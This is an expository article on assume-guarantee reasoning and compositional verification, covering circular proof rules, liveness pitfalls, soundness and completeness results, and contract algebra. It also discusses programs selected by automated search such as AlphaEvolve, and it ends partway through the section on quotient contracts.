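# Assume-guarantee reasoning and the limits of compositional verification for optimized artifacts

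## What is assume-guarantee reasoning, and what is an optimized artifact?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a large system behaves correctly by examining its parts one at a time. The proof shows that each part meets its guarantee as long as its surroundings behave as assumed, and then that the other parts do behave that way. The method grew out of work on program proofs in the 1960s and 1970s, and it applies to both hardware and software. Most papers on it assume that a person designed each part. But a growing number of parts now come from automatic search, in which a computer generates many candidate programs or circuits and keeps those that score well on some check.

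### A function and its caller

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array. It compares the value with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats on the other half, so an array of a million elements takes about twenty comparisons. It returns the right index if the array is sorted. On the unsorted array 7, 2, 9, a search for 7 starts at the middle element, 2. Since 7 is larger than 2, the search discards the left side, where the 7 is, then checks the 9 and reports that 7 is absent.

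The routine is a *component*, a part of a system that receives inputs (the array and the value) and controls outputs (the index). Its *environment* is everything it interacts with, including other components. In this case, the environment is the calling code and the machine the routine runs on. An *assumption* is a condition on the environment, here that the array is sorted. A *guarantee* is what the component must do when the assumption holds, here return the position of the value or correctly report its absence. A component's assumption and guarantee together make a *contract*. A *trace* is a step-by-step record of one run. The trace of the failed search above does not break the contract, because the assumption was false before the routine started. The fault is in the calling code. To *discharge* an assumption is to prove that the surrounding components meet it. If the calling code sorts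 the array first, a proof that the sorting works discharges the routine's assumption.

A verifier can easily define the environment too narrowly. Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that a binary search contained a bug even though the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved it correct and tested it for a well-known textbook. The program finds the middle of a range by adding the lower and upper index and halving the sum. *A Survey of Binary Search* explains that on a very large array, the sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can store. With ordinary 32-bit integers, this takes an array of more than a billion elements. Programmers have argued since about whether the algorithm or the integer type is to blame. In contract terms, the routine also assumed that the sum of two indices fits in an integer, and nobody had written that assumption down. Hoare had already described, in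 *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), three things a machine may do when a number grows too large: give no result, return the largest number it has, or wrap round to zero. He wrote that a proof that depends on one of these behaviours must list it among the program's preconditions.

Every guarantee depends on some assumption of this sort. Abadi and Lamport observe in *Open Systems in TLA* (1994) that no system behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough.

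Guarantees also differ in what it takes to refute them. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, so a finite run can refute it, such as one in which the routine returns a wrong index. A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, which no finite run can refute. "The routine eventually returns" is a liveness property, because however long the routine has run, it might return at the next step. "The routine returns within thirty comparisons" is a safety property, because a thirty-first comparison refutes it. Leslie Lamport introduced both terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). They generalize the older notions of partial correctness (any answer the program gives is right) and termination (the program does give an answer) to programs made of several processes.

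### Why checking the whole system fails

All this becomes more useful as a system gains parts, though for a single routine it may seem like more trouble than it saves. One way to check a system is to explore every state it can reach, where a state is the value of everything the system stores at one moment. Model checking algorithms do this automatically for systems with finitely many states.

A model checker can quickly examine every state of a component that has 100 states. Two such components running together have up to 100 × 100 joint states, because each can be in any of its states whatever state the other is in. Each further component multiplies the maximum by 100, so ten components have up to 100^10, or 10^20, joint states. A checker that examined a billion joint states a second would need about 3,000 years to cover that many.

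In practice many combinations never occur, and compact ways of representing sets of states have made it possible to check larger systems. But the number of states still generally grows exponentially with the number of processes (Grumberg and Long, 1994). In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010), Namjoshi and Trefler call this "state explosion" the main obstacle to using model checking in practice.

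Assume-guarantee reasoning makes the number of states to check closer to the sum of the components' state counts than to their product. If a five-state description captures everything about the other nine components that affects one component's promise, checking that component against the description covers at most 500 joint states, and ten such checks cover at most 5,000. This saving depends on having the descriptions and proving that the other components satisfy them. Namjoshi and Trefler warn that finding the right intermediate assertion can be difficult.

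### How the method developed

The form of the contract goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper. Hoare wrote P{Q}R to mean that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, the assertion R will be true when Q finishes. The triple doesn't guarantee that Q finishes. Two triples can be chained when the assertion proved for the end of the first program is the precondition of the second, and a programmer may replace any subroutine with another that satisfies the same triple. The scheme suits a program whose variables nothing else changes while it runs.

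Concurrent processes break that condition. Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, give the example of a shared variable x that starts at 0 while one process adds 1 to it and another adds 2. Taken alone, the process that adds 1 finds x = 0 and leaves x = 1, but the other process can spoil that proof by acting sooner. So Owicki and Gries weaken the assertions. The process that adds 1 finds x equal to 0 or 2 and leaves it at 1 or 3; the process that adds 2 finds x equal to 0 or 1 and leaves it at 2 or 3. Now neither process can falsify anything in the other's proof, both conclusions hold at the end, and only x = 3 satisfies both. (Each addition has to be indivisible. If one process can read x before the other has written it, an addition can go missing.)

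Their general method is to prove each process correct by itself and then check every assertion in its proof against every assignment in the other processes. They thought testing was a poor substitute, because tests may never produce the particular order of events that exposes an error.

Cliff Jones objected that a team can't run this check until all the processes are written, so it may discover a wrong assumption only after building on it. He proposed specifying interference for each process from the start, first in *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference* (1981) and again in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983). A rely-condition states which changes by others the process must tolerate, and a guarantee-condition limits the changes it may make.

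In another example from Owicki and Gries, two processes look for the first positive entry in an array, one at even positions and one at odd. Each marks the position where it has found a positive entry and stops once it has reached the lower of the two marks. This works because a mark only moves down. If the odd mark could rise after the even process had stopped, the even process might have left entries unexamined. In Jones's terms, each process guarantees that its own mark never rises and relies on the other's mark never rising. With those conditions and a statement of the intended result, two programmers could write the two processes without seeing each other's code.

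*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) covers processes that share no variables and communicate only by messages. It specifies each process by a pair of assertions modeled on preconditions and postconditions. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) combines the component specifications into one for the network and proves the network's safety properties by induction on the number of messages sent.

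Amir Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) contributed a language for describing behavior over time, with the order of events as its basic concept. This suits operating systems and network protocols, which run indefinitely and have no final state for a postcondition to describe. His *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1984) extended temporal logic from whole programs to their modules. In the notation that Namjoshi and Trefler use, {f}M{g} means that every run of the component M that satisfies the assumption f also satisfies the guarantee g. Combining such triples requires its own proof rules because f can constrain the environment for as long as the component runs, whereas Hoare's P described only the moment before the program began.

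### Verifiers

Search needs a *verifier*, which is any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. Verifiers differ greatly in how much they check. Work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs, includes examples of four kinds.

A proof checker checks that each step of a formal proof follows by the rules of a logic. A theorem checked this way holds for every input that satisfies its assumption, including inputs nobody has thought of, but it guarantees only the property it states. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used a second AI system to prove that a mathematical construction found by AlphaEvolve was correct, and a third to formalize the proof in Lean, a widely used proof checker.

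A test suite runs a component on a finite set of inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. A single failure shows that the component is faulty, but passing every test doesn't show that it works on untried inputs. A series of binary-search puzzles in Communications of the ACM illustrated this difference. Readers could reject each faulty version by finding one case where it failed, but the sixth version required an argument that it was correct. In the *AlphaEvolve* white paper, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) evidently recognized this limit too. They compared rewritten code for a neural-network operation with the original on random inputs throughout the search, and human experts then confirmed the final version for all possible inputs.

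A simulator runs the component in a model of its environment. For example, Novikov and colleagues scored rules for assigning jobs to machines in a simulated data center with historical workloads. The result depends on both the component and the model, so it applies to the real environment only to the extent that the model resembles it.

A benchmark measures performance on a fixed collection of tasks. Novikov and colleagues timed a matrix-multiplication routine on Google's own chips, using input sizes collected from the routine's users. Speed is not evidence that the routine's answers are right, but the search could change only how the routine split up its work, so the underlying mathematical operation stayed the same.

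### Artifacts that a search selects

An *optimized artifact* is a program, circuit or policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a search selected because a verifier scored it highly. The definition depends on this selection, not on who or what wrote the candidates, so it includes a function chosen because it ran faster than ten thousand others. It excludes a function that a language model writes in one go and an engineer reads and accepts. Optimized artifacts are older than language models. Novikov and colleagues trace the automatic search for faster code back to the 1980s, through systematic enumeration, genetic search and random sampling.

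AlphaEvolve is a current example of the process. The user supplies an initial program, with markers around the blocks that may change, and an evaluation function that gives each candidate one or more scores, where higher is better. The initial program must be complete, but its functions can be as crude as returning a constant. The system draws a parent program and a few others for inspiration from a database of earlier candidates, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with passages of code to find and their replacements. The system applies the change, evaluates the result, and stores promising candidates in the database as possible parents for later rounds. Evaluation can run in stages of increasing difficulty, so that the system rejects weak candidates without spending much computation on them. In the version that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully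 Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, only the top-ranked correct programs return to the database.

One product of this loop is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program, through 15 successive changes to such things as how the program measured its own errors, and that program found the procedure. Anyone can check the 48 multiplications by algebra without knowing how the search program arrived at them. Georgiev and colleagues report that programs evolved in this way are not easy to interpret, even where mathematicians can analyze the objects they find. But a scheduling rule or a piece of compiled code is itself deployed, and other components have to work with whatever it does.

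The technique has spread beyond one laboratory. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version of the loop, matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, has since announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to the company's cloud customers.

A contract normally comes from someone who knows why the part works and can derive its assumptions from that reason. A programmer who writes a binary search knows that the array must be sorted, because only then does a middle element that is too small mean that everything before it is also too small and can be discarded. Hoare thought a proof would help to explain "not only what is happening but why". Lamport, looking back on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, went further and faulted proofs that rely on a record of a program's past, because what a program does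 next depends on its present state and such proofs miss the real reason it works.

Novikov and colleagues describe a division of labor in which a human defines the "What?" and the system figures out the "How?". The language model may give a rationale for a change, but the evaluation function scores the code whether or not the rationale is true. Suppose a search for a lookup routine used only test arrays that were sorted, free of duplicates and shorter than a thousand elements. The winning routine might depend on any of these facts or none, and its score would be the same. People can put some of what they know into the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, reports that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints that best guided the system toward valid solutions. Knowing those constraints helps experts decide what to ask for,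 but it doesn't tell them what a particular winner depends on. If a search found the part, what replaces a designer's knowledge of why it works?

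## When do separately proved parts make a correct whole?

Once a part has a proved contract, the rules for combining proofs apply to it in the same way whether an engineer designed it or a search found it, and regardless of why it works. But even when every part has a proved contract, the conclusion about the whole can be false if parts rely on each other.

### When only one part relies on the other

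Take a system made of two components, M₁ and M₂, that should have a property P. The simplest rule has two premises:

1. M₁ satisfies P whenever its environment satisfies the assumption A.
2. M₂ satisfies A in any environment.

If M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy P. Every run of the combined system is also a possible run of M₂, so A holds in it. It is also a possible run of M₁, so P holds too. For example, M₂ could sort an array before M₁ runs a binary search on it.

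The rule extends to a chain of components, each of which assumes what the one before it establishes. Namjoshi and Trefler compare this to a pipeline, and remark that it is unintuitive when two components exchange a series of messages to reach a joint result. There, an engineer would rather say that each component behaves correctly as long as the other does.

### When each part relies on the other

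In this example, a client sends requests to a server and receives replies. A request is outstanding if the client has sent it and the server has not yet answered it. The client's counter goes up by one with each request and down by one with each reply, and the client sends a new request only when the counter is below 4. The server stores waiting requests in a four-slot buffer, which it fills and reads in rotation.

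Neither component works in every environment. Suppose the client has sent requests 1 to 4, and a faulty server answers request 1 twice. The counter drops to 2, so the client sends requests 5 and 6, and now five requests are outstanding. Or suppose a faulty client sends five requests before the server has answered any. Request 5 overwrites request 1 in the buffer. The server then reads five entries in rotation and answers requests 5, 2, 3, 4 and 5 again. So each component has a conditional contract:

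- The client keeps at most 4 requests outstanding if the server never sends more than one reply per request.
- The server never sends more than one reply per request if at most 4 requests are outstanding.

When each component's assumption is the other's guarantee, proving both conditional contracts does not, in general, prove that both guarantees hold. Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, gives a short counterexample. Both components are free to do anything, and both guarantees are the same statement, say "no message is ever lost". Each contract is then trivially true, because its assumption and guarantee are identical, but the two components may still lose every message. Abadi and Lamport had acknowledged in *Composing Specifications* (1993) that the reasoning behind their own composition principle is circular, because it uses all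 the guarantees to prove the assumptions, while each guarantee depends on an assumption.

Time breaks the circle. Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, a thesis supervised by Orna Grumberg and Sharon Shoham with help from Corina Păsăreanu, uses a form of contract with a delay of one step. The notation M ⊨ A ▷ P means that for every run of M, of any length k, if the first k − 1 steps satisfy A, then all k steps satisfy P. With g₁ and g₂ as the guarantees of the two components, the circular rule has three premises:

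1. M₁ ⊨ g₂ ▷ g₁
2. M₂ ⊨ g₁ ▷ g₂
3. Any run that satisfies both g₁ and g₂ satisfies P.

The conclusion is again that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

To apply the rule, let M₁ be the client and g₁ the guarantee that at most 4 requests are outstanding. Let M₂ be the server and g₂ the guarantee that it answers only requests it has received, and each at most once. Let P be the property that the number of requests minus the number of replies is always between 0 and 4. Each step consists of one message, which arrives immediately.

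For premise 1, suppose the server has kept its promise through step k. Every reply so far has answered a different request, so the client's counter equals the number of outstanding requests. If step k + 1 is a request, the client sent it when the counter was at most 3, so at most 4 requests are outstanding afterwards. If step k + 1 is a reply, the number outstanding cannot rise, even if the reply is a duplicate. The client therefore keeps its promise at step k + 1 regardless of what the server does at that step.

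For premise 2, suppose at most 4 requests have been outstanding at every step through k. Then the server has never overwritten a waiting request. If step k + 1 is a reply, it comes from a slot that holds an unanswered request, so it is the only reply to that request. If step k + 1 is a request, the server sends nothing and can't violate its guarantee at that step. A fifth outstanding request would cause a wrong reply only at a later step.

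Premise 3 follows by arithmetic. If each reply answers a different request, the number of requests minus the number of replies is the number of requests outstanding, which is never negative and, by the client's guarantee, never above 4.

Both promises hold before the first message because nothing has happened yet. If both hold through step k, premise 1 extends the client's promise to step k + 1 and premise 2 extends the server's. By induction, both hold at every step. Abd Elkader proves the general rule by contradiction, applying the same reasoning to the shortest run in which either promise fails. Both promises held one step earlier, so by premises 1 and 2 neither can fail at the last step.

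The circular rule can also make the assumptions smaller. In an example from Abd Elkader, one component sends data and another acknowledges it, and the two signals should alternate. On its own, the receiving component, M₂, could accept a second item before acknowledging the first, but its partner never sends one. Under the non-circular rule, the assumption A has to allow for that second item, because M₂ must satisfy A in any environment. Under the circular rule, each guarantee only has to cover what a component does when it runs with its partner.

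Still, the circularity is partly a matter of presentation, since Namjoshi and Trefler show how to turn a circular proof into a non-circular one and back. For the client and server, the non-circular assumption A would be "the client's promise holds at each step if the server's promise has held at all earlier steps". The client satisfies A in any environment, and the server together with A yields both promises. But Abd Elkader points out that this only moves the induction over steps into A.

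### Promises that something will eventually happen

The same circular reasoning fails for liveness properties. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example with two processes that share variables c and d, both initially 0. One repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d.

Suppose one process promises that c is always 0 and another promises that d is always 0. Each process keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other variable has been 0, so by induction both stay at 0. This follows from the contracts alone, so it holds for any two processes that meet them.

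If the promises are instead "c eventually becomes 1" and "d eventually becomes 1", each process still meets its contract, because its own variable becomes 1 if the other variable becomes 1 and stays there long enough for the process to copy it. But when the two run together, both variables remain at 0 forever. Each assumption is false in that run, so neither process has violated its contract.

The induction does not apply here because it needs a first step at which something goes wrong, and there is none. Even after a million steps at 0, c might still become 1 at the next one. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission". A verifier that checked each process against its own contract would pass both.

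*Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* (Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar case from industrial hardware. In its simplified version of a real design, a master unit requests reads and writes, and a slave unit responds. Read data can arrive in two parts, while a write gets a single confirmation. The engineers wanted two guarantees: that the master eventually accepts every write confirmation the slave offers, and that the slave eventually sends the last part of a read once the master has accepted the first part.

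Both units processed responses in strict order through a two-entry queue. In the failing case, the master's queue holds the first part of a read and one write confirmation. The slave has a second write confirmation to deliver, followed by the last part of the read. The master can't accept the confirmation until the read is complete, and the slave can't send the last part of the read until the master accepts the confirmation, so they deadlock.

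Model checking both units together showed that each promise fails. But when Agarwal and colleagues checked each unit separately, assuming the other unit's promise, both checks passed. Real designs can be too large for the combined check, so an engineer might have only the two passing results and conclude that there is no deadlock.

Agarwal and colleagues then turned the promises into safety properties by adding deadlines. With a deadline of 8 clock cycles for the master, the slave's check failed if its own deadline was 9 cycles or less, the master's failed if the slave's deadline was 12 or more, and both failed at 10 or 11. Other deadlines for the master gave similar results, so the checks caught the deadlock whichever deadlines were chosen. However, someone has to pick deadlines long enough that the checks don't flag acceptable behavior as an error.

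### Abadi and Lamport's repair

Abadi and Lamport require a component's guarantee M to last at least one step longer than its assumption E about the environment. If the environment satisfies E through step n, the component must satisfy M through step n + 1. This is stricter than the obvious reading of the contract, "if E holds throughout the run, M holds throughout the run", which permits a run in which the component breaks M first and the environment breaks E later. They argue that the stricter reading rules out no actual component, since only a component that could predict a future violation by its environment could take advantage of the looser one.

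In practice, their theorems also require every assumption to be a safety property, though a guarantee may include liveness. This is because the proof must derive each assumption from the safety content of the guarantees, meaning whatever a finite run could refute. "Eventually becomes 1" has no such content, so the two copying processes can't meet this requirement. Yih-Kuen Tsay later gave composition rules that permit liveness properties as assumptions.

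One example is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. One process reduces a when a is larger, and the other reduces b when b is larger. In a more detailed version, the process for a can't read both variables at once. It copies b into a private variable, compares a with the copy, and subtracts the copy from a if a is larger. This works only if b does not change while a is the larger number, since the process might otherwise subtract an outdated value. The detailed process for b makes the matching assumption about a.

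Their Decomposition Theorem discharges both assumptions using the simple versions of the processes. The simple process for b changes b only when b is larger, as the detailed process for a requires. So the proof never has to consider the two detailed processes together, which is what reduces the work for larger components.

Composition can require further conditions that neither part's specification includes. When Abadi and Lamport joined two queues to make a longer one, the specifications of the two queues did not imply the specification of the longer queue in the style they had chosen. The two specifications allowed one queue to accept an item in the same step that the other released one, but the longer queue's specification allowed only one such event at a time. Abadi and Lamport had to assume that the outputs of different components never change simultaneously.

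Software tools can lose the one-step margin without warning the user. Agarwal and colleagues describe a unit A that sends packets to a unit B, which stores them in an eight-entry buffer. A counter tracks the number stored. A guarantees that it never pushes the counter above 8, and B guarantees that it never removes a packet when the counter is 0. If a bug makes B remove one anyway, the four-bit counter wraps from 0 to 15, which violates A's guarantee at the next step.

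Some model checkers discard any run that can't continue without violating an assumption. When B is under test, A's promise is the assumption, so such a tool discards exactly the runs that reveal B's bug and reports B as proved. In effect, it uses A's promise at step k + 1 to prove B's promise at step k. Agarwal and colleagues recommend rewording A's promise as "A sends nothing when the counter is at 8". A counter at 15 doesn't violate the reworded promise, so the tool keeps the faulty run and the check correctly fails.

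### McMillan's repair

Excluding liveness assumptions is a significant limitation because some systems have liveness guarantees that depend on each other. *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) gives the example of a processor that uses Tomasulo's algorithm, which runs instructions as soon as their inputs are ready instead of in program order. Each instruction waits until other instructions have computed its inputs. Proving that every instruction eventually produces a result therefore requires assuming that its inputs eventually arrive, and proving that they arrive requires assuming that other instructions eventually produce results.

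McMillan attaches each promise to a starting time. "If an instruction is waiting at time t, its inputs arrive at some time after t" is a separate claim for each t. No finite run can refute any of these claims, but each is true or false of a complete run, so they can be proved by induction over t. To prove a claim for time t, one may assume the other promises for all times up to t − 1. One may also assume some of them for time t, provided they come earlier in an order that the user fixes. With a finite set of promises, every circular chain of assumptions must therefore include at least one promise that is assumed only up to time t − 1.

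The processor has such a link because an instruction that produces a value always enters the machine at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it. The claim about inputs at time t therefore depends on the claim about results only up to t − 1, while the claim about results at time t may use the claim about inputs at time t. The whole proof reduced to five model-checking problems with at most 20 state variables each, and took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II. It covers any number of registers, waiting slots and execution units.

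McMillan's test correctly rejects the copying processes. At time 0 there are no earlier times to rely on, and only one of the two promises may be proved by assuming the other at time 0. The other promise, that its process's variable becomes 1, would have to be proved without that assumption, which is impossible. Agarwal and colleagues also found that every way of applying McMillan's rule to the deadlocking hardware includes a check that fails. Rushby's *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (2001) gives a machine-checked proof that the rule is sound.

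The delay matters for safety properties too. In another example from Agarwal and colleagues, unit A drives a signal f, and unit B copies f to a signal g within the same clock cycle. The engineers want to show that both signals are always on. When checking A, they assume that g is always on and that g is never on while f is off. Together these assumptions imply that f is on, so the check passes whatever circuit drives f. When checking B, they assume that f is on, so its copy g is on. Both checks pass even if A switches f off. McMillan's ordering would rule out this pair of checks, since each uses the other's conclusion at the same step.

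Even so, Agarwal and colleagues report that engineers often use a simpler rule, which assumes all the neighbors' properties at all times and requires no ordering. An ordering over many properties is hard to maintain, and McMillan's conditions are awkward to write in the standard language for hardware properties. The simpler rule is unsound for liveness properties, but it works for safety properties except in a few corner cases, including the same-cycle loop and the discarded runs.

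### True properties that a sound rule can't prove

A rule is sound if it never proves anything false, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A sound rule is safe to use even if it is incomplete, but a failed proof could then mean either that the system is wrong or that the rule is too weak.

The non-circular rule is complete because, whenever M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P, the assumption A can be a full description of M₂'s behavior. But checking M₁ under that assumption is as much work as checking the whole system. Namjoshi and Trefler call the rule "trivially complete" and say that this seems to be the nature of completeness proofs for compositional reasoning.

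Namjoshi and Trefler found that circular rules already in use were not complete even in this sense. In one of their examples, two processes juggle four tokens. Process 1 has a left and a right hand, l₁ and r₁, and process 2 has l₂ and r₂. At every step, each token moves to the next hand in the cycle l₁ → r₁ → l₂ → r₂ → l₁. All four hands start with the value "true", so they always hold "true". But a rule that Namjoshi and Trefler derive from McMillan's can't prove this for l₁ and l₂ from the promises "l₁ is always true" and "l₂ is always true", because the next value of l₁ comes from r₂, which neither promise mentions.

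Abadi and Lamport's rule fails on a different example. One process keeps copying y into x. The other repeatedly sets y to true and clears it only when x is already true. Both variables are therefore true infinitely often. But proving that the copying process makes x true infinitely often requires assuming the same of y, and the rule excludes liveness assumptions of this kind.

Abadi and Lamport had written that their decomposition theorems are complete for showing that one composition implements another, but that this completeness is "of no significance", because decomposition helps only when a proof splits naturally into parts with simple assumptions. Namjoshi and Trefler take incompleteness more seriously, because examples as small as theirs suggest that engineers will meet the problem in real designs. Their counterexample fixes in advance which process must meet which specification.

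Their remedy is to let the prover add helper assertions, h₁ for M₁ and h₂ for M₂, which need not appear in the property that the system is supposed to have. To prove that g₁ and g₂ always hold, it is enough to show two things:

1. If g₂ and h₂ have held at every earlier step, then in M₁ h₁ holds now, and g₁ holds now if h₂ does.
2. If g₁ and h₁ have held at every earlier step, then in M₂ h₂ holds now, and g₂ holds now if h₁ does.

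For the jugglers, the helpers are "r₁ is true" and "r₂ is true". For the copying example, the helper is "y is true infinitely often". Namjoshi and Trefler prove that this rule is sound and complete. They also show that the helpers need to include only variables that the two processes share, as long as any assumption about the outside world also includes only shared variables. This supports the common belief that compositional proofs are easier when the interface between components is narrow.

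### Why Maier's theorem doesn't contradict this

The two results are compatible, even though Maier's title appears to rule out such a rule, because Maier uses particular definitions of both "compositional" and "complete".

A rule in Maier's sense has premises, a conclusion and a side condition. The premises are statements such as "system s₁ satisfies p₁ wherever p₂ holds", and the conclusion is a statement about s₁ and s₂ running together. The side condition is any further requirement on the systems and properties, and its purpose is to exclude unsound uses. A rule is circular if its premises do not imply its conclusion without the side condition. It is compositional if it meets both of these requirements:

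- No premise refers to s₁ and s₂ in combination.
- The side condition is built with "and", "or" and "not" from conditions that each mention at most one of the two systems, along with any of the properties.

The one-step delay can be a side condition of this kind. The condition "s₁ keeps p₁ for one step longer than p₂ holds" mentions only s₁, and the matching condition for s₂ mentions only s₂.

Maier calls a rule sound if the conclusion is true whenever the premises and the side condition are. A rule is complete if the side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are, so the side condition never blocks a true conclusion whose premises have been established. Maier proves that no compositional circular rule is both sound and complete, provided the range of possible systems is rich enough, as it is in the usual models of systems and their runs.

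The idea of the proof can be illustrated with a family of systems X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which all allow a common set of behaviors and each allow one extra behavior of their own. When two systems run together, only the behaviors that both allow remain. Let p₁ and p₂ both be the property "only the common behaviors occur". Both premises of the circular rule are then automatically true, because each assumes the property it concludes. The conclusion is true when X₅ runs with X₃, because they share only the common behaviors, but false when X₃ runs with a copy of itself, because both copies allow the same extra behavior.

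A sound and complete side condition would therefore have to be true whenever the two systems are different members of the family and false whenever they are the same. But a compositional side condition consists of a fixed number of yes-or-no tests on each system separately. Suppose there are ten tests on s₁. These can give at most 1,024 patterns of answers, so among 1,025 systems at least two must produce the same pattern. If those two are X₃ and X₅, the side condition has the same value for (X₅, X₃) as for (X₃, X₃), so it is wrong for one of these pairs.

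Namjoshi and Trefler use a different notion of completeness, in which a rule is complete if, whenever its conclusion is true, some choice of helper assertions makes its premises true. The prover can choose new helpers for every pair of systems, so a helper can contain as much information about a system as the proof requires. For X₅ and X₃, a helper could describe exactly which extra behavior X₃ allows. In Maier's setting, the premises are fixed and the side condition has only its finite set of tests.

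According to Maier, a sound compositional circular rule can be complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense only if it uses assertions that don't appear in the conclusion. Namjoshi and Trefler's own rule uses h₁ and h₂ for this, and Abd Elkader's uses g₁ and g₂, which need not appear in P. The completeness proof for Abd Elkader's rule takes each guarantee to be everything the component does at its interface. Someone has to find these assertions, by hand or with an automatic search. Maier notes that each check then deals with a simpler system, but finding the proof becomes harder.

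### When decomposition is worth the work

Lamport came to doubt that splitting a proof by components is usually worthwhile, and makes the case in "Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder" (1998). The prover has to invent assumptions about each component's environment and check the conditions of a composition theorem. Even in the best case, according to Lamport, the prover still carries out the same steps as in a direct proof.

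Splitting the proof also doesn't change how fast the work grows. Lamport's rule of thumb is that the length of a proof increases with the square of the length of the detailed specification. The specification of one high-level algorithm for keeping copies of data consistent was 50 lines long, and the specification of a protocol for the same kind of task in a new computer was 1,900 lines long. Lamport expected the protocol's proof to be about 1,500 times as long as the algorithm's.

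Lamport allows two exceptions. Decomposition is worthwhile when it makes the parts small enough for a model checker, because most of the extra work is then automated. McMillan and the hardware engineers use it this way. Decomposition is unavoidable when a component may go into several different systems. Its designer can't check it against components that nobody has built yet, so the contract has to state everything the component needs from them.

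## What must a contract state, and which properties escape it?

A designer who has only the contracts of the neighboring parts can use an algebra of contracts to calculate what two connected parts promise together, or what a missing part has to do, before anyone builds it. The algebra handles cases where one part depends on another but not the reverse. It can't settle a circular dependence by itself, and it can't express some kinds of secrecy at all.

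### Calculating with contracts

In the algebra, a contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee, each of which is true or false of a complete run. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, call an environment valid if it satisfies A, and an implementation valid if it satisfies "if A, then G". A valid implementation can do anything in a run where A is false, so the contract allows any run that satisfies G ∨ ¬A (G or not A).

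A new contract (A, G) refines an old contract (A′, G′) if a component that meets the new one can always replace a component that meets the old one. This takes two conditions:

1. A′ implies A, so every environment that suited the old component suits the new one.
2. G ∨ ¬A implies G′ ∨ ¬A′, so the new contract allows no run that the old one forbade.

Suppose a search routine's old contract assumes that the array is sorted and has no duplicates, and guarantees that the routine returns the value's position. The new contract assumes only that the array is sorted, and guarantees that the routine returns the position of the value's first occurrence. The new assumption is weaker and the new guarantee is stronger, so every caller of the old routine can use the new one.

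When two components with contracts (A, G) and (A′, G′) run together, the algebra gives the pair this contract, where ∧ means "and":

- Assumption: (A ∧ A′) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′)
- Guarantee: (G ∨ ¬A) ∧ (G′ ∨ ¬A′)

The guarantee is that each component satisfies its own contract. The assumption is the weakest condition that, together with this guarantee, makes both A and A′ true. Its terms A ∧ ¬G and A′ ∧ ¬G′ describe runs in which a component breaks its contract. The guarantee already excludes those runs, so the assumption can safely include them, which avoids restricting the environment more than necessary.

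For a sorting routine followed by a binary search, let S mean "the array is sorted" and R mean "the search reports correctly". The sorter's contract is (true, S) and the search's is (S, R). The combined assumption is S ∨ ¬S ∨ (S ∧ ¬R), which is always true, and the combined guarantee is S ∧ (R ∨ ¬S), which simplifies to "S and R". The sorter's guarantee discharges the search's assumption, so the pair assumes nothing about its environment.

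The client and server from the earlier proof give a different result. The client's guarantee, g₁, is that at most 4 requests are outstanding, and the server's, g₂, is that it sends at most one reply to each request received. The client's contract is (g₂, g₁) and the server's is (g₁, g₂). The combined assumption is then (g₂ ∧ g₁) ∨ (g₂ ∧ ¬g₁) ∨ (g₁ ∧ ¬g₂), which simplifies to g₁ ∨ g₂. The combined guarantee is (g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) ∧ (g₂ ∨ ¬g₁).

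| Client's promise g₁ | Server's promise g₂ | Combined assumption | Combined guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | true | true |
| holds | fails | true | false |
| fails | holds | true | false |
| fails | fails | false | true |

So the guarantee is only that either both promises hold or neither does. The assumption would rule out the case where neither holds, but it concerns only messages between the client and the server, so nothing outside the pair can make it true. A run in which the client sends a fifth request and the server answers some request twice satisfies both contracts, because each component's assumption is false.

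The algebra can't soundly settle this, because the two processes that copy each other's variables have contracts of exactly the same form, and neither of their promises holds. The client and server differ because neither can be the first to fail, but a formula about complete runs doesn't record which one failed first. The inductive proof has to supply that information.

### The contract of a missing part

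The algebra can also run backwards. Given a target contract (A, G) for a whole system and the contract (A′, G′) of a part that already exists, the *quotient* is the contract for whatever is missing:

- Assumption: A ∧ (G′ ∨ ¬A′)
- Guarantee: (A′ ∧ G) ∨ ¬A ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′)

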